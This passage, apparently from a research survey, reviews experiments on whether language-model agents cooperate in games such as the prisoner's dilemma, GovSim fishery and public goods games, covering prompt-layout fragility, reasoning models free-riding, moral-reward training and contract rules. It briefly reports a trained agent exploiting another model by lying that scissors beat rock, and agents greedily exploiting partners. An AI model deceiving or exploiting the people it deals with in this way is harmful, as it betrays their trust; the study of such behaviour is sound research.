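Later mistakes can do more damage than a bad opening. Against a partner that always cooperates, a player that defects by accident in 1% of rounds would cooperate 99% of the time, and one that does so in 10% of rounds would cooperate 90% of the time. If each player instead faced a copy of itself, and both copies defected for the rest of the game after the first accident, the average cooperation rates over ten rounds would be about 91% and 42%. The difference between the two players would grow from 9 percentage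 points to 49.

Ye and colleagues measured this by also having the same models play four fixed opponents: one that copies the model's last move, one that plays at random, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The table gives the size of the change in cooperation in percentage points, averaged over the four for fixed opponents.

| Model | Bullets, fixed opponents | Bullets, self-play | Table, fixed opponents | Table, self-play |
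|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

For three of the models, switching from paragraph to bullets had a much larger effect in self-play than against fixed opponents. For GPT-5.2, the effect was 75 points in self-play and 27 against fixed opponents. Part of this difference may come from the choice of fixed opponents, because one that always defects gives any sensible player a reason to defect under either layout, which lowers the average effect.

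DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, with a difference between layouts of 10 points against fixed opponents and about 1 in self-play. Its copies may have settled into the same way of playing under both layouts, which would keep the self-play difference small.

Something like that must have happened with GPT-5.2 and the table. In self-play, its results with the table and the paragraph are almost identical, but against the fixed opponents they differ by 59 points on average. No difference can exceed 100 points, so GPT-5.2 must have played differently against at least three of the four opponents. The table restored its cooperation with a copy of itself but not its earlier way of playing. This is a problem for all the studies that use only self-play, which can hide a difference as easily as it can magnify one.

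Escalation of this kind requires players to react to each other, and not all models do so strongly. In the rescaled games of Han and colleagues, all five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Qwen was even slightly less likely to choose Option B after its partner had chosen it. Escalation is therefore a less likely explanation for the effects of scale, particularly since some of the largest effects already appear in the first round.

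### An audit for simulations

Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers test their simulations for this sort of fragility before drawing conclusions from them, and propose a procedure for doing so. The researcher states a claim, lists the features of the simulation that could be varied, and decides whether each has a meaningful counterpart in the situation being studied. For example, a social network in which like-minded people are more closely connected has one, but the use of bullet points to describe a persona doesn't. The researcher also decides, before looking at any results, how much they can vary without undermining the claim.

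A claim is judged robust if it holds under all the variations, limited in scope if it holds under only some of the meaningful conditions, implementation-sensitive if meaningless choices overturn it, and inconclusive if the tests are too few or too imprecise. Ye and colleagues judged the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive because of the bullet points.

The amount of testing should depend on the claim. In their earlier position paper, Ye and colleagues argue that evidence for a mechanism needs a stronger audit than an exploratory result, and that policy advice needs a stronger one still. This seems sensible, but the result of an audit also depends heavily on how much change it tolerates. When Ye and colleagues changed how the prompt presented the record of earlier rounds, GPT-5.2's cooperation moved by up to 6 points. They hadn't set a tolerance, so they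 leave open whether that change matters. An audit also covers only the variations that someone thought to include, and few people would have made testing bullet points a priority.

The same researchers found that layout matters outside games too. They simulated a social network of 100 agents discussing AI regulation and again changed personas from bullets to prose. GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but picked the same person to respond to only 55% of the time. The 55% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the agreement rate between two runs with identical prompts, because agents that sample their answers will often differ anyway. But the change did have a consistent direction, with GPT-5.2's agents responding to people with different views about 5 percentage points more often when personas were written in prose.

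### Differences between models and within one model

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both invariance studies and in Affonso's ranking, so we can compare its cooperation rates.

| Study and condition | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Affonso, neutral labels and a mix of opponents | about 40% |
| Han and colleagues, average of all conditions | 41.5% |
| Han and colleagues, Vietnamese, factor 0.01 | 17% |
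| Han and colleagues, Chinese, factor 1 | 69% |
| Ye and colleagues, persona as a paragraph, self-play | at least 77.7% |
| Ye and colleagues, persona as bullets, self-play | at most 22.3% |

The last two figures follow from the size of the drop, because a rate that falls by 77.7 points must start at 77.7% or higher and end at 22.3% or lower. The two papers may not have used exactly the same version of the model, since Han and colleagues name a build from October 2025, while Ye and colleagues give only the model's name.

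The similarity between the first two rates is more likely a coincidence than evidence of a stable disposition. Affonso's figure averages ten games with neutral letters, while Han and colleagues' figure of 41.5% averages cooperative and selfish suspects in five languages. The latter includes conditions as far apart as 17% and 69%, so a different choice of languages would have changed it. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, changing only the layout of the persona shifted Haiku's cooperation rate by 78 points, more than the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models.

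That comparison sets the largest known effect within a model against the spread between models, so it exaggerates the within-model effect. For a fairer comparison, Han and colleagues calculated an average for each of 250 combinations of model, language and scale, then examined what accounts for the variation among those averages.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which model it is | 45.4% |
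| Each model's own response to scale | 17.9% |
| Each model's own response to language | 17.0% |
| Response to scale that the models share | 5.8% |
| Response to language that the models share | 1.5% |
| Scale and language in combination | 3.6% |
| Remainder | 8.7% |

The model is the largest single factor, but slightly more than half of the variation lies within models. Differences between models are about twice as large as the effects of scale, which in theory shouldn't matter.

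These figures leave out the persona, because each of the 250 averages combines cooperative and selfish agents. Qwen therefore looks like one of the steadiest models in the study, with a rate between 40% and 49% at every scale, even though its rate was about 80% for cooperative agents and 7% for selfish ones. By a rough calculation from the published persona effects, counting the two personas separately would reduce the share of variation due to the model to under a quarter, and about two-thirds of the added variation would come from Qwen. But a persona is an instruction, so a model's response to it is weaker evidence against dispositions than a response to units or bullet points.

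The order of the models was more stable than their individual rates. At all eight scales from 0.25 upwards, Grok, Gemini and GPT each cooperated more than Claude and Qwen. This pattern broke down only at the two smallest scales, where Grok fell to last place at 0.01 and below Qwen at 0.1. Subject to the doubts about how each model interpreted Option B, this is some evidence of a lasting difference between the models, at least for payoffs of ordinary size. Changing the layout of a persona is a harder test, since it moved GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by more than 75 points and DeepSeek by about 1. Running Affonso's 25 models with the same persona in several layouts would show whether their ranking holds across layouts.

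## Whether abler models cooperate more

Later experiments have produced mixed results on whether abler models cooperate more. In GovSim, abler models have mostly done better, as expected if agents exhaust a shared resource because they don't think through the effects of their own catches. But in public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas, reasoning models have mostly cooperated less than ordinary ones.

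### More models at the lake

Curvo and colleagues ran the GovSim fishery with eight of the original models and four others, three times each. They then repeated the runs with the universalization sentence, which states the sustainable limit. The table gives the average number of months, out of twelve, that the stock lasted.

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
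| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek-V3, one of the additions, did as well as GPT-4-turbo. Its agents caught 119 tons each over the year without the sentence, almost the maximum of 120. Without the sentence, agents running on GPT-4o-mini, another addition, took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake. Like Llama-2-70B in the original study, they seem to have divided the lake fairly without leaving any fish to breed. With the sentence, they caught the full 120 tons each over the year.

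These results fit the foresight view fairly well. The three models that managed the lake unaided were among the most capable, and most of the others improved once the prompt stated the limit. The two Llama-2 models emptied the lake even then, so a model apparently needs some ability to use the hint. However, three runs are very few. If the runs are independent, surviving all three is compatible with a true survival rate as low as about 30%.

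### Japanese prompts and mixed groups

Curvo and colleagues also translated the fishery prompts into Japanese, expecting that a language associated with a more collectivist culture might encourage restraint. DeepSeek-V3 again lasted twelve months, GPT-4o eleven and GPT-4o-mini one. The researchers conclude that the language made no significant difference.

That is true of survival, but survival is a coarse measure. DeepSeek-V3's average catch fell from 119 tons in English to 86 in Japanese, while GPT-4o's rose from 71 to 87. GPT-4o-mini's catches, which had been perfectly equal, became very uneven. The paper doesn't report the spread of the Japanese results, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The able models still did well in Japanese, and the weak one failed in both languages.

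In another experiment, different models shared a lake.

| Group | Runs that survived, out of three | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 3.7 |

Curvo and colleagues infer that strong models can guide weak ones. In one example, four DeepSeek-V3 agents catch 10 tons each in the first month, while the GPT-4o-mini agent catches 20. The DeepSeek agents ask it why and propose a limit of 10 tons, and it catches 10 the next month.

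The last row of the table doesn't fit this account. Groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents kept the lake full in every run, but the fish stock collapsed every time four of these agents shared the lake with one GPT-4o-mini. About 69% of all catches in the mixed groups exceeded the sustainable limit. GPT-4o-mini made only a fifth of the catches, so the GPT-4-turbo agents must have overfished too, in at least about 60% of their catches.

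The GPT-4-turbo agents may have kept catching 10 tons each after that had stopped being sustainable. As in the earlier example, a single catch of 20 tons in the first month lowers the limit to 8 tons each, and five agents who go on catching 10 empty the lake in the fourth month, which is about when these groups failed. The DeepSeek-V3 agents made the same mistake in the conversation above. One of them argued that catching 10 tons each would leave 50, but the lake held only 80 tons by then, so it would leave 30. The DeepSeek-V3 agents corrected this in later months, but the GPT-4-turbo agents didn't. Even models that pass the standard test may therefore be relying on a number that works only for a full lake.

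### Taking out the trash

Curvo and colleagues then replaced the fish with trash that accumulates in a home shared by five housemates. Removing it takes time and resources, and the house becomes unlivable if the trash reaches 100 units. They tested eight models that had failed in the fishing scenario. Five of them, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, kept the house livable for twelve months in every run, and Llama-2-7B did so in one run out of three.

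The researchers call the two scenarios mathematically equivalent and attribute the difference to loss aversion, a tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. If the scenarios really were equivalent, the difference would seriously undermine the foresight view, because changing the scenario from a lake to a house can't have improved Llama-3-8B's ability to plan.

But the incentives don't seem to match, judging from the paper's description. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes the trash prompts or the rule for scoring the agents, so a reader can't check the equivalence. A fisherman gains from every ton he catches, and the group fails if its members catch too much. Removing trash is a burden to the housemate who does it, and the group fails if too little is removed. That makes the trash scenario more like a public goods game.

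An agent that names a large number without thinking will ruin the lake but keep the house clean. GPT-4o-mini habitually claims a fifth of everything, which would remove all the trash. The models' success at keeping the house clean therefore shows some willingness to do work for the group at a loss to themselves, but it is little evidence of whether they look ahead.

Familiarity with household chores may also have helped. In one conversation, DeepSeek-V3 agents who had fallen short of an agreed 15 units each discussed taking turns doing extra, an idea that never came up in the lake scenario.

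### A newer model without conversation

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model released in February 2026, on all three GovSim stories. The five agents couldn't talk to each other. The researchers varied the instructions on how to reason and ran fifty games per story under each. They reported survival as a percentage of the twelve months, which the table converts into months.

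| Instruction | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Predict what the others will do, then respond | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Work out how the group should divide the task | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

With the simplest instruction, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, still lasted four times as long in the fishery scenario as in the factory one, although the arithmetic is the same in both. In 2024, groups of GPT-4o agents had survived the full simulated year in the fishery without talking. Newer models clearly don't always cooperate more, though Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was never among the strongest models of its time.

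Yuan and colleagues argue that predicting the others backfires in GovSim, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Such mistrust is hard to distinguish from greed in the original experiments. Their results only partly support this argument. The prediction instruction in the table slightly lengthened survival on average. A second version, which has agents infer each other's intentions, shortened survival to 3.5 months in the fishery and 1 month in the pollution story. A third, which has agents test hypotheses about the others, lengthened it in all three stories.

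The instruction that worked best told each agent to decide whether the resource was contested and, if so, how to divide it. It didn't state the sustainable limit. When the researchers removed the part about who owns what, average survival fell from 10.2 months to 7. The agents then tended to divide the whole stock among themselves, as GPT-4o-mini had done. So the model could manage the resource, but usually did so only when its instructions drew its attention to the group.

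### Reasoning models that pay less into the pot

The strongest evidence against a simple link between ability and cooperation comes from a public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split them equally. If all seven are in one group, a player gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes.

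Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups. In one, members could afterwards spend tokens to add one token to another member's payoff or remove three. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
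| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The four models that contributed the most were ordinary models, and the reasoning models all contributed less. Llama-3.3-70B gave about 94% of its tokens, while o1-mini gave 27% and mostly free-rode. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that improving a model's reasoning may make it less cooperative.

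The three settings of o3-mini are a better test of this claim because they compare one model at different levels of reasoning. They give some evidence against it, since contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. This trend is uncertain because the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the figure for o1-preview. The main comparison also has a weakness. Every reasoning model came from OpenAI, and none of the ordinary models is the same model with its reasoning turned off, so the gap could come from other differences in how OpenAI trained its reasoning models.

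More cooperative models didn't always earn more, either. GPT-4o-mini contributed 60% more than o3-mini at low reasoning effort but earned less, partly because its agents spent more on punishing each other.

One o1-mini agent's notes show how it began to free-ride. In the first round it joined the group with punishments, contributed 10 tokens "fostering cooperation", and ended with a loss after other members punished it. It then moved to the other group. It contributed nothing there because, it wrote, the others were unlikely to give more in future without rewards or penalties, so keeping its tokens was the best strategy.

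To check that the pattern didn't depend on the setup, the researchers varied the rules for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini. When the multiplier is higher, a player loses less by contributing and the group gains more. Yet o1-mini's contributions fell from 27% to 7% when the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, while Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94% at every multiplier. Neither model responded as a careful planner would, though each variation was run only once.

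Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote the game as a community project in which members "invest" and choose between an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group. Llama-3.3-70B again gave 94%, while the share of o1-mini's contributions at or below 5 tokens dropped from 69% to 46%. They take this as evidence that phrasing matters little, which seems right for Llama. The drop for o1-mini is large enough to count against that conclusion, but it is hard to trust because it comes from one run.

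### One model with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models, each pair from the same developer. In its public goods game, four players each decide once whether to give their points to a pot that doubles. A player gets back half of what it gives, so it ends up with more points by keeping everything, whatever the others do. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

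| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 and 20 | 95 and 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 and 2 | 96 and 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 and 93 | 100 and 96 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. The Claude comparison is probably the cleanest, because it uses the same model with reasoning switched on or off, and cooperation fell by 6 points or less. DeepSeek-V3 was already defecting without long reasoning. If reasoning by itself produced selfishness, it should have affected Claude about as much as it affected Gemini. In Affonso's ranking, too, reasoning ability explained less of the variation than the developer did.

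Li and Shirado also added reasoning to GPT-4o, without changing the model, by having it break the decision into steps and answer them in order. Cooperation dropped from 96% with no added steps to 33% with fifteen. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. This is good evidence that reasoning can change the choice, but it is less clear that deliberation itself was responsible. GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in the example Li and Shirado give, the last one is to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", an instruction that would tend to make a model keep its points.

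In a single round, a selfish player who understands the game perfectly keeps everything, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning models misunderstood it. It is better evidence of the models' goals than of their ability to achieve them.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

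The researchers told the models only that "future interactions are uncertain", deliberately leaving out that the game would repeat. This kept the models from reciting textbook advice about repeated games, but it also withheld the main fact a far-sighted player would need. The o1 groups' low earnings therefore show how much a group can lose through selfish play, but not that o1 would have played selfishly if it had been told about the later rounds.

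### Calculating one round at a time

*SODE* proposes a more specific fault: reasoning models do calculate, but only for the current round. Its authors tested small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, in prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds, and told them the length in advance. In the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, they found calculations like the following. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns

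5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1,

while cooperating earns 3*p*. The first is always larger, so the model defects.

The calculation is correct for one round, but it wrongly treats *p* as fixed, when the partner's next move depends on what the model does now. The models played scripted partners, so the loss from defecting is easy to work out. The most generous partner always cooperates after the model cooperates. After the model defects, the partner cooperates 18% or 36% of the time, depending on its own last move. Always cooperating with this partner earns 3 points a round, while always defecting earns an average of about 2.2 over a long game.

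Qwen3-8B was also the reasoning model that cooperated more steadily after a reminder about the long run. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners widened from 53 percentage points to 80. The reminder states only that the best choice for one round may not give the best total. The model already had the payoffs and the number of rounds, so it had the information to work this out without the reminder. This is some of the best evidence that a model can be capable of foresight without using it.

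The extortionate partners cooperate just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, while usually taking the larger share. Against the harshest one, always cooperating earns about 1.9 points a round and always defecting earns 1, so a selfish player with perfect foresight would keep cooperating despite the unfairness. But Qwen3-8B's cooperation quickly collapsed, with and without the reminder. The reminder seems to have made the model better at returning favours, which isn't quite the same as planning for the highest total.

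Only one reasoning model received the reminder, and others may react differently. Before any reminder, Olmo-3-7B-Think hardly distinguished between generous and extortionate partners.

Showing models more of the past doesn't reliably increase cooperation either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports how often models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning and were given histories of different lengths. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when given one past round and 25% when given eighty, although its results varied widely at the longer lengths. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time at every length. It was just as steady in the public goods game, and these results don't show whether it used the history at all.

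### Where foresight favours restraint

The two sets of results may be compatible, because looking ahead leads to different choices in different games. At the lake, overfishing reduces an agent's own later catches even if nobody retaliates. In a public goods game, the pot does not carry over between rounds, so keeping tokens reduces a player's later earnings only if the others respond by giving less. A selfish agent that reasons better should therefore limit its fishing but keep its tokens in a short public goods game.

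GPT-4o-mini is the best example in support of this account. It emptied the lake in the first month, but in the game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues it contributed about three-quarters of its tokens and never free-rode. A willingness to share combined with poor foresight explains both results, while greed does not. The one-round results for o1 and Gemini also fit, because reasoning led those models to the choice that is best for a selfish player.

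The 15-round game fits less well. Suppose all seven players contribute everything, and each earns 32 tokens a round, leaving out the tokens for rewards and punishments. A player who keeps its 20 tokens once earns 47.4 in that round. If the others then stop contributing, it earns 20 in every later round. By the same condition as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contributing pays if the chance of another round is at least

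(47.4 − 32) / (47.4 − 20) ≈ 0.56.

So foresight can favour contributing in this game too, provided the others respond. It makes sense for an o1-mini agent to keep its tokens if it expects the others to free-ride whatever it does. But seven copies that all reason this way end up with 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 46.8 for the Llama groups.

Expectations also matter at the lake. Users of a renewable resource may overuse it even when each plans ahead, because whatever one leaves, another can take. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite the classic analyses of this problem, by Levhari and Mirman (1980) and Dutta and Sundaram (1993). In Dutta and Sundaram's analysis, users who each plan only for themselves can end up worse off than they need be, but they don't always deplete the resource.

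Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, studied simple learning programs instead of language models. The programs played the GovSim fishery in groups of up to 200 and learned by trial and error to maximize their own long-run reward. A method called Kant-Q did better than standard methods, such as one that treats the other players as part of the environment. A Kant-Q program updates its estimates only after rounds in which everyone happened to take the same action, so it learns what happens when everyone acts alike. Kant-Q sustained the fish stock with equal catches. Its assumption that others will choose alike is reasonable for copies of one program, but Bharadwaj and colleagues note that a defector can exploit it.

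Another result doesn't fit the account. Even with extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 93% of the time in a single-round game where keeping its points would have earned it a higher score. Something besides its own score presumably influenced its choices.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies agents that can share information without losing anything. It reports that OpenAI's o3 often treated the exchange as a negotiation, describing one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the task involved no market or money. GPT-4.1-mini rarely talked this way but still did poorly because it handled the task badly. Better reasoning would probably help GPT-4.1-mini, but o3's obstacle was that it misunderstood the situation, which a model can do even when it reasons very well.

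## Whether training or rules can make cooperation hold

Developers can get cooperative agents without waiting for models to reason better. They can train a model to cooperate, or change the rules so that even a selfish agent benefits from cooperating. Either approach is useful only if the agents keep cooperating when the prompt, the partner or the payoffs change.

### Rewarding a model for moral play

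In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a very small model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave the model a table of payoffs and both players' moves from the previous round, then asked it to choose "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). The prompt never mentioned cooperation. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

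Training repeats a cycle. The model answers the prompt, its partner moves, and a program scores the answer with a number called the reward. After five such games, a learning algorithm adjusts the model slightly to make answers with higher rewards more likely. The researchers ran this cycle 1,000 times against tit-for-tat and penalized any answer other than the two actions. The agents differed only in the reward.

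| Reward for each move | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| A penalty of 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise nothing | To avoid defecting against a cooperator almost completely |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |

Defecting against tit-for-tat works poorly in the long run, but each reward covered only one round, so the selfish agent presumably learned to ignore how its partner would respond in the next.

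To test what carried over from training, Tennant and colleagues renamed the actions "action3" and "action4" and added four other games. The agent with the penalty still almost never defected against a cooperator. The agent trained to raise the combined score did worse. In one of the new games, both players get 4 points if both choose the second action and only 1 if both choose the first. An agent trying to raise the combined score should prefer the second action there, but this one kept choosing the first. Its training in the prisoner's dilemma had taught it to choose the first action more than to raise the combined score.

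Another test kept the original labels but swapped their meanings. The selfish agent had learned to choose "action2", which now meant cooperate, so it looked very moral, while the morally trained agents looked worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, but reversing only one made little difference.

The successful test with new labels is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Cooperation was still the lower-numbered option and still came first in the table, so a model that had only learned to pick that option would pass. The agent with the penalty had learned something more, because it mostly defected after its partner defected. Still, *MoralReason* (2025) fairly objects that the training and test games are too similar to establish generalization.

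The trained agents played much as before when the prompt was reworded to describe the payoffs in sentences. When it gave no payoffs and asked, for example, whether to clean the house with a flatmate or leave the flatmate to do it alone, their choices moved closer to random but still leaned the way they had been trained. The partner in the main transfer tests chose its moves at random, so these tests don't show how the agents would cope with someone trying to exploit them.

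### Transfer beyond the training game

*The Memory Curse* provides better evidence of transfer. The researchers collected written reasoning from a public goods game, kept the examples that focused on long-run results, and trained Mistral-7B to imitate them. With eighty rounds of history in the prompt, the model's cooperation rate was 15 to 79 percentage points higher than before training across four games, three of which were new to it. The cooperative action had a different label in the new games, so the model can't have learned only to choose a particular label.

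The trained model may still have learned to cooperate regardless of the situation. The researchers selected the training examples for their reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Copies of one model played each other in all four games, with a 99% chance of another round, so constant cooperation would have done very well. Testing the model against a partner that always defects would help distinguish foresight from a fixed habit of cooperating. The researchers describe the training as a probe of what causes cooperation to fail, not as a solution.

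*Pedagogical Games* reports that training on purely numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only with repeated public goods games, not with two-player games of reciprocity, and only when the game's difficulty suited the model's ability. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, however, found some transfer from the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Training with moral rewards made a larger model steadier, though not fully steady, under hostile role instructions in new scenarios, but somewhat reduced its accuracy on an ethics test.

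Practice on games can also backfire. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tried to teach agents to cooperate by having them play a series of increasingly complex games. This practice lowered the agents' payoffs by 27.4% in a public goods game with punishment.

### Training that holds up against greedy partners

An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, but training an agent only to raise its own score tends to make it exploit others. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind led models from several families to play greedily in all three of their games.

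In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, which is worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the player who values the coins more takes all of them, the average is 50. Since the hands change every round, both players gain over time from being honest and taking turns. After ordinary training, the agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for every coin.

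The researchers' remedy is a method called Advantage Alignment. In reinforcement learning, the "advantage" of a move is how much better it turned out than the average result in the same situation. Ordinary training reinforces moves in proportion to the agent's own advantage, *A*. Advantage Alignment uses

*A* + *βγHB*,

where *B* is the partner's advantage in that round, *H* is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting more, *β* sets the strength of the extra term, and *γ* discounts later rounds.

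Suppose a move helps the partner, with *B* = 3. If the game has gone well for the agent and *H* is 2, the extra term is 6*βγ*, and training encourages the move. If it has gone badly and *H* is −2, the term becomes −6*βγ*, and training discourages the move. The agent therefore learns to help partners who have treated it well and to stop helping those who haven't.

The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The "cooperative" agents learned from the two players' combined score, much like one of the agents in Tennant and colleagues' experiment.

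| First agent and partner | First agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and its copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents using the new method gained less than full cooperation would have given them, but they lost little to greedy partners. They also took some advantage of cooperative ones.

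Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent, which is a demanding test because the new agents search for the opponent's weaknesses. One learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they ran with little reasoning, partly by telling it that scissors beat rock. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agents found no way to profit from greed and learned to cooperate.

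The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in garbled output. The researchers noticed that behaviour depended on the requested answer format and settled on one format. Their results show that agents can keep cooperating with new partners in the game they trained on, but not whether they would still cooperate if that game were described differently.

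### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Changing the rules does not require agents to be inclined to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of rules in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and two other dilemmas. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0.

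- **Repetition** has the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and shows them the last three rounds. By the condition for repeated games, cooperation can pay if this probability is at least (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or one half.
- **Reputation** gives each player a new partner every round, along with a record of that partner's recent games. A longer version also includes the past games of the partner's earlier partners.
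- **Mediation** lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan they know in advance. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. If your partner delegates, you then get 2 points for delegating and 1 for defecting on your own.
- **Contracts** let players agree on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2 points. Betrayal then earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 1. Cooperation now pays more whatever the other player does, as it would with any payment above 1 point.

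The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, and then voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under all four kinds of rules, provided that the games with several rounds are likely enough to continue. Everyone defecting is also stable, so the proof doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that six models achieved, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. The last column gives results from a simulated population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

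| Rule | All models equally common | After higher scorers spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, shorter record | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed every round. The margins of error for reputation are too wide to tell which record worked better, but the agents didn't use either record well. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked slightly better when further rounds were less likely, although the threat of a bad reputation should then matter less. Mediation and contracts avoid this problem because they work within a single round, and they did well across mixed groups of models.

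Without any of these rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more, about half the time in three of the four games. In Affonso's results, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in every first round. But each game here lasted one round, and the prompt told agents to maximize their own points. Defection was the right way to follow that instruction, so the result is weak evidence that the models are selfish by default.

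The near-perfect scores in the last column partly reflect the disappearance of models that handled the rules badly, such as GPT-4o, which got only about a quarter of the possible gain under mediation. Contracts could distribute the gains very unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have earned under full cooperation, because of payments from others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%.

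The simulation also enforces every contract automatically. Companies that deploy agents would need someone to enforce theirs, and points in a game are easier to transfer than most things people care about.

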